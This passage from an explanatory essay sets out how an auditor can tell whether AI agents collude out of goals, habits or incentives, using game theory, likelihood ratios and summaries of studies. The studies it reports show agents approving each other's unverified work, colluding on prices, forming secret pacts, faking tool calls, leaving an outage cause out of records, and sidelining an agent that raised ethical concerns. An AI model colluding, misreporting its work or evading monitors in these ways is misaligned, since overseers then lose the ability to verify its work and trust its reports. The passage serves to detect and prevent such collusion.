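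The researchers changed a disposition, which may not have been a goal. They built the vector from pricing behavior, so it may have changed which prices the model treated as reasonable, or how readily the model responded to a price cut with one of its own. Someone who sees only the prices can't distinguish either change from a desire for high prices.

An auditor who considers habits separately faces the same problem. Suppose 10 percent of reviewer models want unvetted code released, 30 percent have a habit of agreeing with whoever asks, and 60 percent have neither. The first two kinds settle on mutual leniency 90 percent of the time, and the third 20 percent. After seeing leniency, the auditor should put the probability that the reviewers have the goal at 19 percent and the probability that they have the habit at 56 percent. Both have nearly doubled, but the habit is still three times as likely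 as the goal, and more evidence of this kind would not change that ratio because both kinds of model produce it equally often.

A habit can be hard to distinguish from a goal. Pierucci and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game, on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles skillfully, but it ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. A habit of moving right would predict much the same behavior as a goal of reaching the end, at least on levels where moving right leads there, so the agent's skill doesn't show which one it had.

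Pierucci and colleagues go further and argue that sufficiently capable models can acquire goals that their training objective does not determine. They cite studies in which larger models chose more consistently between pairs of outcomes, and a review that found no clear example of fully intentional power-seeking in current systems. Such findings are relevant to the auditor's prior because they concern how commonly models have goals of their own. The auditor can't use them to estimate how much more often a model with a particular goal would settle on leniency than a model without it.

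### When the pattern belongs to the group

Both views so far explain the equilibrium in terms of individual agents. A third view is that looking for individual goals is a mistake, because some patterns exist only at the level of the group. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of termites. It makes little sense to say that one termite aims to build a mound, but ascribing that goal to the colony helps predict its behavior. The report recommends ascribing goals only when this helps with prediction. By that standard, a set of moderation bots might have a collective goal of shifting users' political views, even if each bot only filters content or increases engagement. The report calls this discussion speculative, and in February 2025 its authors knew of no example of collective agency among language-model agents.

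The best evidence that groups can behave worse than their members comes from Shen and colleagues' study of AI organizations, which compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks. Ten were consulting assignments modeled on cases in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. The other two were software projects: the news recommender and a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. In each task, the most profitable solution conflicted with the ethical one.

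In one assignment, a bank asked how to earn more from consumer loans. A single Claude Opus 4.1 agent declined to target the most profitable customers, which it considered predatory lending, and proposed financial health programs instead. According to Shen and colleagues, an organization of agents running on the same model proposed finding customers in low-income zip codes and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the organization scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

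Single agents refused such assignments more often, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score, so refusals could exaggerate the gap between single agents and organizations. But across the consulting tasks, removing all refusals reduced the gap only from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a seven-point scale. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from organizations also found the organizations' proposals less ethical, by 0.38 to 0.72 after rescaling.

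Shen and colleagues trace the gap to two features of the organizations. Agents with narrow roles, such as searching the web or projecting costs, did their part without considering what the whole proposal would do. And when an agent raised an ethical concern, others ignored its emails and then left it out of later ones. To see how strong this second effect could be, suppose each of five agents independently has a 40 percent chance of refusing, and the others carry on without those that refuse. The organization then refuses only if all five agents do, which happens about 1 percent of the time. So an organization can produce an unethical proposal even if none of its agents has that goal.

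A smaller, less formal simulation produced a similar failure. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes five agents running a fictional service company after an outage at an important customer. Each agent summarized the cause in terms of its own role and passed the summary on, until the company's records no longer included the cause. The billing system falsely showed that the outage had stopped in time to avoid a review and a credit for the customer. All five agents received the decisive evidence, but none corrected the record. A single agent given the same scenario did not make this mistake. The team behaved well in several other scenarios the author had tried, so the result shows that this kind of failure can happen but not how often.

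Comparing the group with a single agent working alone gives useful evidence about individual goals. Suppose a model that wanted to exploit borrowers would make a predatory proposal in 80 percent of its solo runs, and a model that did not would do so in 5 percent. A solo run without such a proposal then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.95, or 0.21. If the organization's behavior had raised the auditor's probability that the model has this goal to 33 percent, one such run would lower it to about 10 percent. This assumes that the goal would also show when the agent works alone, which it would not if the agent hides the goal whenever it alone would be held responsible.

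Even so, the individual agents matter. When Shen and colleagues replaced Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 in the consulting tasks, single agents' ethics scores rose by only 0.07, but the gap between single agents and organizations almost disappeared. The two models therefore differed in a way that barely showed when agents worked alone. This supports the claim by Pierucci and colleagues that tests of single agents can miss problems that arise between agents. It also means that the group's behavior still depended on a disposition of its members. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a gap similar to Opus 4.1's, while the two GPT models tested mostly did not. One of the GPT models scored low on ethics even when alone, and the other struggled to send emails in the right format.

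These organizations also don't clearly have goals of their own. Describing the consultancy as trying to make money predicts its proposals well, but someone had told it to make money. To attribute a goal to the group itself, an observer would have to see the group steer toward an outcome that neither its instructions nor its members' incentives explain, and return to that outcome after a disturbance, as a termite colony repairs its mound. The agents in the Hugging Face incident came closer because they had shared projects and rules that newcomers adopted, though most of them also had to pass the same impossible task.

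### A thousand approvals and one observation

An auditor with a thousand lenient approvals might want to multiply a thousand likelihood ratios. If the observations were independent and each had a ratio of 4.5, the combined ratio would be about 20 after two observations and over three million after ten, at which point any reasonable prior would no longer matter.

But if the thousand approvals all come from one pair, they are closer to a single observation. The pair settled on leniency once, and after that each worker had reason to continue whether or not it had a goal. Only the first few reviews, before the pair settled, provide much evidence about why it became lenient.

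Different pairs are better evidence, but not if they run on the same model with the same prompt. Suppose that, under incentives only, there is a 10 percent chance that something they share, such as the wording of the prompt, makes every pair lenient. Otherwise, each pair has an independent 11 percent chance of becoming lenient, so the overall chance for any one pair is still about 20 percent. Suppose also that if the model has the goal, all its copies share it, and there is a 90 percent chance that every pair is lenient. One lenient pair then gives a likelihood ratio of 4.5 and two give 8.1, but no number of pairs can give more than 9. If the auditor starts with a 10 percent probability that the model has the goal, that probability can never rise above 50 percent.

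In practice the auditor won't know how strong the shared causes are. *Robust Likelihood Ratio Tests for Incomplete Economic Models* warns that if the selection mechanism can vary freely from one experiment to the next, the outcomes may depend on one another in unknown ways, and the usual statistical approximations can fail.

A pattern across unrelated games is stronger evidence, because a cause specific to one game cannot explain it. Suppose a suspected goal favors one equilibrium in each of three games. Agents with the goal reach each favored equilibrium 90 percent of the time, and agents without it 20 percent, independently in each game. Seeing all three gives a likelihood ratio of 91, which raises the probability of the goal from 10 to 91 percent. Three pairs of copies in one game, with the shared causes described above, give a ratio just below 9.

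The independence is again an assumption. A general habit of agreeing with colleagues could produce leniency in reviews, restraint in the pace game and smooth division of tasks. If 10 percent of models without the goal have such a habit, the ratio cannot exceed 9 here either. The auditor therefore needs games in which the habit and the goal favor different actions. For example, a colleague might propose a check that would keep unvetted code out of the release. A reviewer that agrees with everyone would approve it, while one that wants unvetted code released would reject it.

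Shen and colleagues' results suggest that at least some dispositions do not extend across tasks. Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap in the consulting and sepsis tasks, but the gap remained in the news recommender. Someone who had watched only the news recommender could have made hundreds of consistent observations and still been wrong about the other tasks.

### Messages and stated reasoning

The messages agents send one another and the reasoning they write before acting can also help explain behavior that payoffs leave ambiguous. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which agents avoided price cuts partly because they anticipated retaliation. Their prices also followed a pattern of reward and punishment, which pointed to the same strategy as their reasoning.

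Messages and actions also matched in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026). Over 31 games of Liar's Bar, a bluffing game, two players with a secret channel exchanged 1,869 messages. In these, they made pacts, called their bond "unbreakable" and chose players outside the alliance as targets. The paper concludes that the pair changed the results of the games through these pacts.

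Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found in *COLOSSEUM* that what agents say can also differ from what they do. They gave teams of agents a common objective, such as dividing up software tickets efficiently, and opened a private channel between two members chosen at random. Nobody told these two to collude. Another model rated the messages for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. To measure collusion in the agents' actions, the researchers calculated how far each agent fell short of the best result it could have achieved given the others' choices, and checked whether the two members with the channel had smaller shortfalls than the rest of the team.

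Across 19 models with ten runs each, the private channel raised the collusion rating of the messages by 0.51 points, a clear effect. The pair's advantage in actions rose by 0.31, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no effect. The researchers call it "collusion on paper" when agents plan to collude but often don't act on the plan. In a follow-up with 50 runs, one model, GPT-4.1 mini, gained an advantage in its actions. Nakamura and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because they had picked the model for its large effect in the first experiment.

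Some of the increase in collusive talk may have been ordinary coordination. In one private message the researchers reproduce, an agent claims a task that suits it, suggests that its partner take another, and proposes that they avoid duplicates. A good colleague would say the same on a public channel. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to talk.

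A plan that an agent writes but doesn't carry out can be evidence against the goal it suggests. Suppose 60 percent of agents with a goal of favoring their partner would write a plan to do so, compared with 20 percent of other agents. The plan alone has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the probability of the goal from a prior of 10 percent to 25 percent. Now suppose 80 percent of the planners with the goal would carry out the plan, but only 30 percent of the planners without it. Then 12 percent of agents with the goal would write a plan and not act on it, compared with 14 percent of other agents. Seeing a plan and no action therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.86, which lowers the probability to about 9 percent, slightly below the prior.

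That changes if the agents could not have carried out the plan. If inaction is equally likely with and without the goal, observing it leaves the probability at 25 percent. Nakamura and colleagues instructed agents running on Kimi K2 to collude, but the agents gained little from it. The researchers then let the colluding agents choose first, so that nobody could take the best options before them. The agents still gained no significant advantage, even though better actions were available. The researchers attributed the failure to poor coordination, so the missing actions are weak evidence of what those agents were trying to do.

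Collusive behavior can also occur without any trace in the text. In the steering experiment from *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, another model read the agents' reasoning and estimated how likely it was that they were colluding. The estimate stayed between 32 and 34 percent whether steering had made the agents compete or collude. A panel of seven judge models, some of them much larger, did no better. But steering is artificial and may break a link between reasoning and action that otherwise holds, so the result doesn't show that reasoning is usually uninformative about collusion.

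Stated reasoning that matches an agent's behavior does not settle what its goals are either. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) compared what nine models wrote with what they did in simulated markets with two or three sellers. They separately measured whether the factors a model named in its reasoning were the ones that statistically predicted its prices, and whether it accurately described its stance toward its competitors. The most collusive model stated its intention to cooperate but misdescribed what drove its prices. GPT-5's reasoning matched its behavior best in the three-seller markets, but it still kept prices above the competitive level.

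In judging whether agents have goals of their own, the content of a statement matters as much as its accuracy. One of Lee and Park's prompts emphasized long-run profit. An agent following that prompt has good reason to write that it wants to avoid a price war, so even an honest statement of that intention has a ratio near 1. *Who Leads and Who Collects* also cites research showing that a model's stated reasoning need not reflect how it arrived at an action. The paper therefore uses agents' written plans only to describe what they did.

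A statement is most informative when it names an aim that neither the instructions nor the incentives explain. Suppose a reviewer writes that it is approving a change in order to get unvetted code into the release. If 10 percent of reviewers with that goal would write this, and 0.5 percent of the others would, perhaps as a joke or in confusion, the likelihood ratio is 20. A prior probability of 10 percent that the reviewer has the goal then rises to 69 percent. Finding no such statement lowers the probability only from 10 to 9 percent, because most reviewers with the goal wouldn't write it down.

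## Tests that change the reward, the partner, the history or the horizon

Agents seldom state a hidden goal, but an auditor can change one condition and see whether the behavior changes. Two explanations may both predict a thousand lenient approvals but make different predictions for what happens once the reward or the partner changes. The next observation after such a change can then have a likelihood ratio far from 1.

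Suppose two workers in the review game are lenient with each other, and the organization replaces worker B with one that A knows is always strict. If A cares only about its score, it becomes strict. If unvetted code is worth more than one point to A, it stays lenient, and it probably also stays lenient if it approves code out of habit. The test would miss a private value of less than one point, because A would still become strict.

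The table shows what three kinds of worker should do in this test and four others. The habit is to act as before.

| Change | Follows incentives only | Acts from habit | Has an own goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pace game reaches a last round that the workers know about | Races | Holds back | Holds back if it cares enough about its peer |
| The auditor makes the peer race once | Punishes, if a threat sustained the restraint | Holds back | Holds back if it cares enough about its peer |
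| The organization stops rewarding lenient reviews | Becomes strict if that now pays better, given what the peer does | Stays lenient | Stays lenient if it wants unvetted code released |
| A strict worker replaces a lenient peer | Becomes strict | Stays lenient | Stays lenient if it wants unvetted code badly enough |
| The organization wipes the worker's memory | Starts again from what it expects of its peer | Keeps a habit from training, loses one picked up on the job | Keeps a goal from training, loses one picked up on the job |

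A habit and a goal often lead to the same behavior, so the auditor usually needs more than one test to separate them.

### A known last round

Suppose worker A in the pace game cares about its own payoff plus a share *a* of its peer's. The table shows how much A would then value each outcome.

| Worker A's choice | Worker B holds back | Worker B races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 + 3*a* | 5*a* |
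| Race | 5 | 1 + *a* |

If B holds back, holding back is better for A when 3 + 3*a* > 5, which means *a* > 2/3. If B races, holding back is better for A when 5*a* > 1 + *a*, which means *a* > 1/4. So when *a* is above 2/3, holding back is best whatever B does. A worker with such an *a* needs no threat of future punishment, so it holds back even in a round it knows is the last. A worker that cares only about its own score races in that round.

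Racing in the last round doesn't prove that a worker has no concern for its peer. If *a* is between 1/4 and 2/3, the worker does best by doing the opposite of what its peer does, so it may race because it expects the peer to hold back.

Cooperation earlier in a game with a fixed end is much weaker evidence, because self-interest can produce it too. Suppose two rounds remain, and worker A thinks B plays tit-for-tat with probability *q* and otherwise races in both rounds. Tit-for-tat means holding back first and then copying A's last move. If A holds back now and races in the last round, it gets 3 + 5 = 8 points against tit-for-tat and 0 + 1 = 1 against constant racing. If A races in both rounds, it gets 5 + 1 = 6 against tit-for-tat and 1 + 1 = 2 against constant racing. So if *q* is at least 1/3, A can expect at least as many points from holding back now, even if it cares only about its own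 points.

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues proved in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982) that a much smaller *q* is enough in a long game. A self-interested player keeps cooperating so that its partner will still think it might be a tit-for-tat player. The number of rounds in which anyone defects stays below a limit that doesn't grow with the length of the game. With the pace game's payoffs and a *q* of 10 percent, the proof guarantees that the self-interested player follows tit-for-tat while more than 62 rounds remain, though Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose. In a second version, each player thinks the other might "enjoy" mutual cooperation. Both players cooperate until the last few rounds in some equilibria of this version, but other equilibria have no lasting cooperation. Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model on people and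 report in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that it seems to predict their behavior well.

Limited foresight can have the same effect. A worker that looks only two or three rounds ahead may treat the game as endless until the end is that close.

Neither explanation covers the last round, where a self-interested worker has reason to defect as soon as it notices that no round follows. The last-round figures in Affonso's experiment are therefore more informative than the overall rates. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57 percent of last rounds and Gemini 3 Pro in none, while people typically cooperate in 10 to 20 percent. Affonso suggests that Claude may not be inclined to reason backward from the end. That would explain its cooperation in earlier rounds better than in the last one, where defecting requires no such reasoning.

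But Claude's behavior doesn't fit a worker with *a* above 2/3 either. Such a worker holds back even when it expects its peer to race. Claude cooperated 93 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and only 4.5 percent of the time after a defection. If about 59 percent of its opponents cooperated in the ninth round, those two rates alone would produce 57 percent cooperation in the tenth. Claude may have kept copying its opponent out of habit, or it may value mutual cooperation in particular, like the players in the second version of Kreps and colleagues' model. The sample is small, since Claude played each type of game only once against each of several fixed programs.

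Changing the payoffs of the last round could help separate these explanations. Suppose a worker that holds back while its peer races gets 2 points instead of 0. A worker with an *a* of 0.8 that expects its peer to hold back now values racing at 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 6.6 and holding back at 5.4, so it switches to racing, even though its own expected points from either choice haven't changed. A worker that values only mutual restraint would not react to this change, but it would race if the payoff from racing while its peer holds back became high enough. A worker acting purely from habit would not react to either change.

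The test also requires the worker to know when the game ends. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compared cooperation rates of 89 to 95 percent with the prediction for a game with a known last round. A correction explained that nobody had told the models about the round limit, so cooperating could have been a sensible response to an open-ended game.

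Even a worker with the right information may misinterpret it. In one transcript from *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Gemini had the correct probability that the match would end after each round, 75 percent, but concluded that it would last four rounds on average instead of 1.33. In the pace game, a 25 percent chance of continuing means a *δ* of 0.25, which is too low for any threat to sustain restraint, while an average of four rounds means a *δ* of 0.75, which is high enough. Gemini based its case for cooperating on this error, and an auditor who saw only its moves could have taken them as a sign of concern for the other player.

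Two workers may also differ slightly in what they know. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible. When the last round begins, an auditor should therefore announce it to both workers and check that each has understood.

### Making one agent deviate

High prices can result from collusion or, as in the two-seller pilot described earlier, from poor pricing. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, distinguished between the two by forcing one seller to cut its price. Their sellers were Q-learning algorithms. Each kept a table estimating the long-run profit from each of 15 prices, given the two prices charged in the previous period. Each seller usually charged the price with the highest estimate but also tried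 random prices, less and less often.

After hundreds of thousands of periods, most pairs settled on stable prices, and their profits were on average 85 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The researchers then made one algorithm undercut the other for a single period before returning to its own strategy. The other algorithm cut its price in response. Both then raised their prices gradually, and in most cases they returned to the old level after five to seven periods. The initial price cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases, and on average it reduced the discounted profits of the algorithm that made it by 3 to 4 percent.

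The most telling reaction came after small forced price cuts, when both algorithms lowered their prices below the forced price before raising them again. This makes sense as punishment, since a system that merely drifts back to its resting point would not lower prices further first.

The researchers also trained algorithms that gave less weight to the future. The profit measure fell from over 80 percent to 16 percent when *δ* was 0.35, and the coarse price grid alone could account for about 12 percent. Algorithms with no memory of past prices also earned little more than the competitive profit. The high prices therefore depended on the algorithms being able to punish each other and giving weight to later periods, as the theory of repeated games predicts.

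The forced price cut reveals a seller's strategy but little about why the seller follows it. Calvano and colleagues gave their algorithms the objective of maximizing profit, so they already knew the goal. A language model might punish a price cut because its score depends on profit, because it was prompted to make money, or because money serves some goal of its own. A seller that merely copies its rival's last move would also respond with a price cut.

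A worker that does not punish may reveal more about its goals than one that does. In the pace game, a worker with *a* above 2/3 has no reason to race after its peer has raced, while a worker whose restraint depends on a threat does have a reason to. However, a worker might fail to punish only because it didn't notice that its peer had raced.

Researchers have to guess what would follow a deviation unless they force one. Lin and colleagues observed that language-model firms never returned to a market they had left, although returning would have raised their short-run profits. They infer that the agents expected retaliation, but the agents might instead have kept repeating a plan from their own notes. Making one firm re-enter would show whether the other retaliates. To learn whether the firms stayed away because they expected retaliation, researchers could tell a firm that its competitor cannot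 respond and see whether it re-enters.

### Stopping the reward

A group can stay in an equilibrium after the incentive that led to it is removed, even if its members care only about their scores. Suppose an organization temporarily gives reviewers in the review game 2 extra points for a lenient review. Leniency is then worth 5 points and strictness at most 4, so both reviewers become lenient. When the organization withdraws the extra points, mutual strictness is an equilibrium again, but a reviewer that expects a lenient peer still expects 3 points for leniency and 0 for strictness. Both stay lenient because of what each expects of the other, so their persistence doesn't reveal a goal.

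*Sticky Collusion* tests persistence directly. Cahyono used the verification task from the earlier mutual-approval experiment, in which agents may accept a peer's work only if they have a complete log, which the channel cannot carry. He let pairs of agents play for reward until both had accepted in two episodes, then saved their transcripts. He resumed each transcript under different conditions, so each pair served as its own comparison. The experiment used 15 such histories for each of three models, with 1,325 runs in all.

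The table shows how often both agents accepted in the episodes after the change. In the rows about memory, the reward also stopped.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
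| 10-point penalty with audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Private reflections removed | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons for verdicts removed | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Past chat removed | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| All memory wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The notice at the start of every episode said that agents would no longer receive rewards and that the verification rule still applied. One Gemini agent wrote, "Now, with no rewards, I'm torn", and then accepted. Pairs that had begun with an open agreement did not stop any sooner than the others. Removing the instruction to maximize reward from GPT-6-Luna's prompt also made no clear difference, and mutual acceptance was 59 percent.

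An agent that cares only about its reward has no reason to prefer either verdict once the reward stops, so continued acceptance doesn't contradict its incentives. But it breaks the rule, and pairs with no history of reward never both accepted. The same model under the same current incentives therefore behaved differently depending on its history.

The penalty deducted 10 points for accepting without the log, but it also changed the game, which makes it a weaker test than it first seems. Suppose 87 percent of the work is correct, as in the earlier experiments with this task. Accepting then lowers an agent's own expected score by 2.6 points and raises its partner's by 7.4. Each agent expects 7.4 points if both accept and 2.6 if both reject. If only one accepts, it expects 0 and its partner expects 10. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which patient agents can sustain mutual acceptance if *δ*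 is at least about 0.35. So even purely self-interested agents might have continued to collude despite the penalty.

GPT-6-Luna's results suggest that reminding the model of the rule was more effective than penalizing it for breaking the rule. The penalty was 10 points with or without the audit message, but mutual acceptance fell to 19 percent only when the message named the violation. The drop under the unexplained penalty was not consistent across histories.

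### Replacing the partner

If mutual acceptance depends on what each agent expects of the other, it should end when one of them starts rejecting. Cahyono tested this by wiping one agent's memory, in effect replacing it with a newcomer. When the reward had stopped, the newcomer never accepted, so no pair colluded. But the agents that kept their memory often continued accepting.

| Outcome after replacing one agent | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
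|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining agent accepts, no reward | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| Newcomer accepts, no reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Collusion re-forms within five episodes, with reward | 15 of 30 runs | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Same, if both agents are new | 2 of 15 runs | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

DeepSeek's agents kept accepting after their partner was replaced with one that always rejected, so a strategy of reward and punishment is unlikely to explain their behavior. The other two models responded to the new partner. Before the replacement, GPT-6-Luna had accepted 88 percent of the time and Gemini 100 percent. Telling the remaining GPT-6-Luna agent about the replacement made no difference.

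When the reward continued, the newcomer rejected in the first episode but often learned to accept. For GPT-6-Luna and Gemini, collusion arose more often with one experienced agent than with two new ones. DeepSeek pairs always colluded within five episodes, so they could not show this difference. Collusion also re-formed in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer ran on a different model. An organization that replaces one offender but keeps rewarding acceptance should expect the problem to come back.

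The partner test works well here because new agents start by rejecting. Cahyono's small pilot with two-seller markets lacked such a baseline. In the three markets that had settled near the monopoly price, both sellers stayed in that range in all 30 later periods if they kept their memory, but in only 9 of 30 after he replaced one of them. The replacement had not restored competition, because new sellers tended to start with even higher prices.

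### What the memory carries

An agent resumed from a saved transcript runs on the same trained model as a newcomer, and the two differ only in the text they have read. If the model had a goal of approving unverified work in every context, the newcomers would have shown it too. Their behavior rules out that goal, but not one that the model pursues only when its record contains evidence that breaking the rule is safe.

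The agents also don't seem to have simply copied their own past behavior. In one control, Cahyono took histories from before the collusion began, when the agents had mostly been rejecting, and changed the rule to allow verdicts based on a summary. In the first episode under the new rule, the agents accepted in 88 of 90 verdicts. However, a new rule gives agents an explicit reason to change, while ending a reward does not, so precedent may still matter when the instructions stay the same.

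A pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories tested more precisely which part of the record matters by varying how many recent episodes each agent could remember after the reward had silently stopped. With a memory of two episodes, the pairs never both accepted again. With five, they both accepted in 24 percent of the first five episodes and none of the next five, by which time every rewarded episode had dropped out of memory. With the full history, the rate stayed at 72 percent throughout. The agents seem to have relied on seeing that acceptance had once been rewarded, since recent examples of unrewarded collusion were not enough to keep it going.

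The strongest evidence about goals comes from a test that repaired the channel. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs could now get through and made one agent's work faulty for three episodes. An agent that wants its partner's work approved should still accept the faulty work, while an agent that has only come to treat a summary as good enough can read the log and reject it. Colluding agents accepted the faulty work in 2 of 135 cases, compared with none for agents whose memory he had wiped. In a related test with GPT-6-Luna, the partner admitted that its answer might be wrong and asked for approval in return for an earlier favor. Colluding agents accepted wrong work in 2 of 27 cases.

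These results fit a learned belief about what counts as evidence better than a goal of mutual approval, at least in this task. How firmly agents hold that belief depends on the setting. Cahyono repeated the experiment with database questions and five GPT-6-Luna histories. Mutual acceptance again continued when the reward ended without notice, in 12 of 25 episodes. Once the agents learned that the reward had ended, they both accepted in only 1 of 25, compared with 56 percent in the coding tasks. His main figures may also overstate how persistent collusion is, because he resumed only pairs that had begun to collude within ten episodes, and slower pairs might stop colluding more easily.

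## Incentive schemes that leave only one equilibrium

The tests described so far start from an existing pattern of behavior. An organization that sets its workers' scores can also act before a pattern forms, by choosing payoffs that support only one equilibrium. Incentives alone then predict a single pattern, so an auditor can identify any departure from it without a theory of equilibrium selection.

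### A guarantee that nobody collects

In the review game, raising the quality bonus, even to 100 points, can't remove mutual leniency as an equilibrium, because a strict worker with a lenient peer gets no bonus when the release fails its audit. The organization has to change what the strict worker gets in that case. Suppose it guarantees worker A 3.1 points, slightly more than the 3 points for leniency, whenever A checks strictly and the release still fails.

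| Worker A's choice | Worker B is strict | Worker B is lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 3.1, B gets 3 |
| Lenient | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

A now does better by being strict whatever B does, as in the earlier version where A got 3.5 points for being strict alone. B has no guarantee, but it will be strict too if it is at least 75 percent sure that A will be. The only equilibrium is the one where both workers are strict. In it, the release passes, both workers get the ordinary bonus, and the organization never pays the guarantee. If B is lenient by mistake in 2 percent of releases, the organization pays an average of about 0.06 points per release for the guarantee.

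The guarantee also changes what an auditor can infer from mutual leniency. Without it, workers guided only by incentives could be lenient anywhere from 0 to 100 percent of the time. With it, they should be lenient only through mistakes or misunderstandings. If those affect 2 percent of pairs, and workers that want unvetted code released are lenient 90 percent of the time, leniency is 45 times as likely among workers with that goal. Observing it then raises the probability that the workers have that goal from 10 percent to 83 percent, although the auditor must still rule out a habit of approving everything.

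A guarantee of 3.1 may not be enough if the workers meet repeatedly. A can secure only 3.1 points per release and B only 3, so by the folk theorem, sufficiently patient workers have an equilibrium in which they alternate between lenient and strict releases and average 3.5 each, even though both would do better by always being strict. Raising the guarantee to 4 removes the alternating equilibrium. A then gets 4 points per release for being strict and 3 for being lenient, whatever B does, so B can't reward or punish A. A is therefore always strict, and B's best reply is to be strict too.

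### What the organization must be able to verify

The original bonus required only an audit of the joint release. To pay the guarantee correctly when a release fails, the organization must also know whether A was strict. If it took A's word, A could be lenient, earn 3 points from its other tasks and claim the guarantee as well. That would give it 6.1 points, more than the 4 it gets for honest work.

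Suppose a check exposes a false claim with probability *d*, and A then loses only the guarantee. Strictness remains dominant if

3.1 ≥ 3 + 3.1(1 − *d*), that is, *d* ≥ 97 percent.

With the larger guarantee of 4, honest strictness earns a full point more than leniency, so the check can be weaker and needs to catch only 75 percent of false claims.

The organization could plant known flaws in A's share of the code or keep a record of the tests A ran. A must not be able to edit that record. Luo and colleagues note that agents in the Hugging Face incident faked tool calls in their own transcripts, and suggest signed tool outputs or append-only logs. B must also know about A's guarantee and believe the organization will honor it.

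### What uniqueness costs

Economists use the term "unique implementation" for designing incentives so that the desired behavior is the only equilibrium. Ordinary contracts for several agents can have unwanted equilibria as well. *Unique Implementation of Incentive Contracts with Many Agents* (Ma, 1988) studies a principal who can't monitor the agents. It shows that if the agents can observe one another's actions, the principal can design a mechanism whose only equilibrium with credible threats produces the outcome the principal would choose if it could monitor them.

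If the agents can't observe one another either, the optimal pay rules typically leave several equilibria. Ma proves that the principal can add stages to those rules and obtain a single equilibrium, which is the best outcome possible without monitoring. The added stages make the scheme more complex, since the agents have to reason correctly through all of them.

With simple bonuses, ruling out the other equilibria costs the firm money. *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2021) builds on a 2004 result by Eyal Winter and illustrates it with two workers whose project succeeds only if both complete their tasks. Suppose a worker loses 1 point by working but is then certain to complete its task, while a worker that shirks completes it half the time. The firm sees only whether the project succeeds.

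- If the other worker works, working raises the chance of success from 50 to 100 percent, so a bonus of 2 is enough.
- If the other worker shirks, working raises the chance from 25 to 50 percent, so the bonus must be 4.

If the firm pays each worker 2, both working is an equilibrium, but so is both shirking. To remove the shirking equilibrium, the firm can publicly offer one worker slightly more than 4 and the other slightly more than 2. The first worker then works whatever the second does, and the second works because the first will. This illustrates Winter's result that identical workers may need unequal rewards. The total cost rises from 4 to slightly more than 6, and the firm pays it every time because the project always succeeds.

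Halac and colleagues show that keeping bonuses secret can lower their total cost. Suppose worker 1 gets a bonus of 4 or 2 with equal probability, and worker 2 knows only these odds. Worker 2 then knows there is at least a 50 percent chance that worker 1 works, so a bonus of about 2.67 is enough for worker 2. Worker 1 knows that worker 2 will work, so it works even when its own bonus is 2. The average total bonus falls to about 5.67.

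The firm can save more by making both workers uncertain about their rank, meaning their place in this chain of reassurance. In the cheapest scheme, each worker thinks it is equally likely to rank first or second, and the two identical workers receive the same pay, about 2.67 each. The table extends the example to five workers, again assuming that the project needs every task.

| Scheme | Total bonus, two workers | Total bonus, five workers |
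|---|---|---|
| Everyone working is one equilibrium among several | 4 | 10 |
| Everyone working is the only equilibrium, with public bonuses | 6 | 62 |
| Everyone working is the only equilibrium, with uncertain ranks | 5.3 | 25.8 |

Guaranteeing a single equilibrium becomes much more expensive as the team grows, because the first worker must be willing to work even if all the others shirk. The guarantee cost nothing in the review game because the organization could verify one worker's strictness. A firm that sees only the team's result must pay larger bonuses to get the same guarantee.

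Secrecy may be hard to maintain among AI workers. Halac and colleagues find that keeping workers uncertain of their ranks saves nothing if they can prove their contract terms to one another. A worker that tells its peer about its bonus might be lying, but a prompt or scoring file in a shared codebase would be proof. *Unraveling Coordination Problems* (2023) also derives equal rewards, but from agents' uncertainty about an underlying condition that affects their payoffs, as in global games.

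### The same models under different rules

Most of the experiments described earlier kept the incentives fixed and changed the model. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *Institutional AI: Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets*, a companion to the paper by Pierucci and colleagues discussed earlier. In their simulated market, two firms each chose how much of two products to make, and the price of a product fell as total output rose. The firms could collude by dividing the market so that each specialized in one product, as in the experiment by Lin and colleagues.

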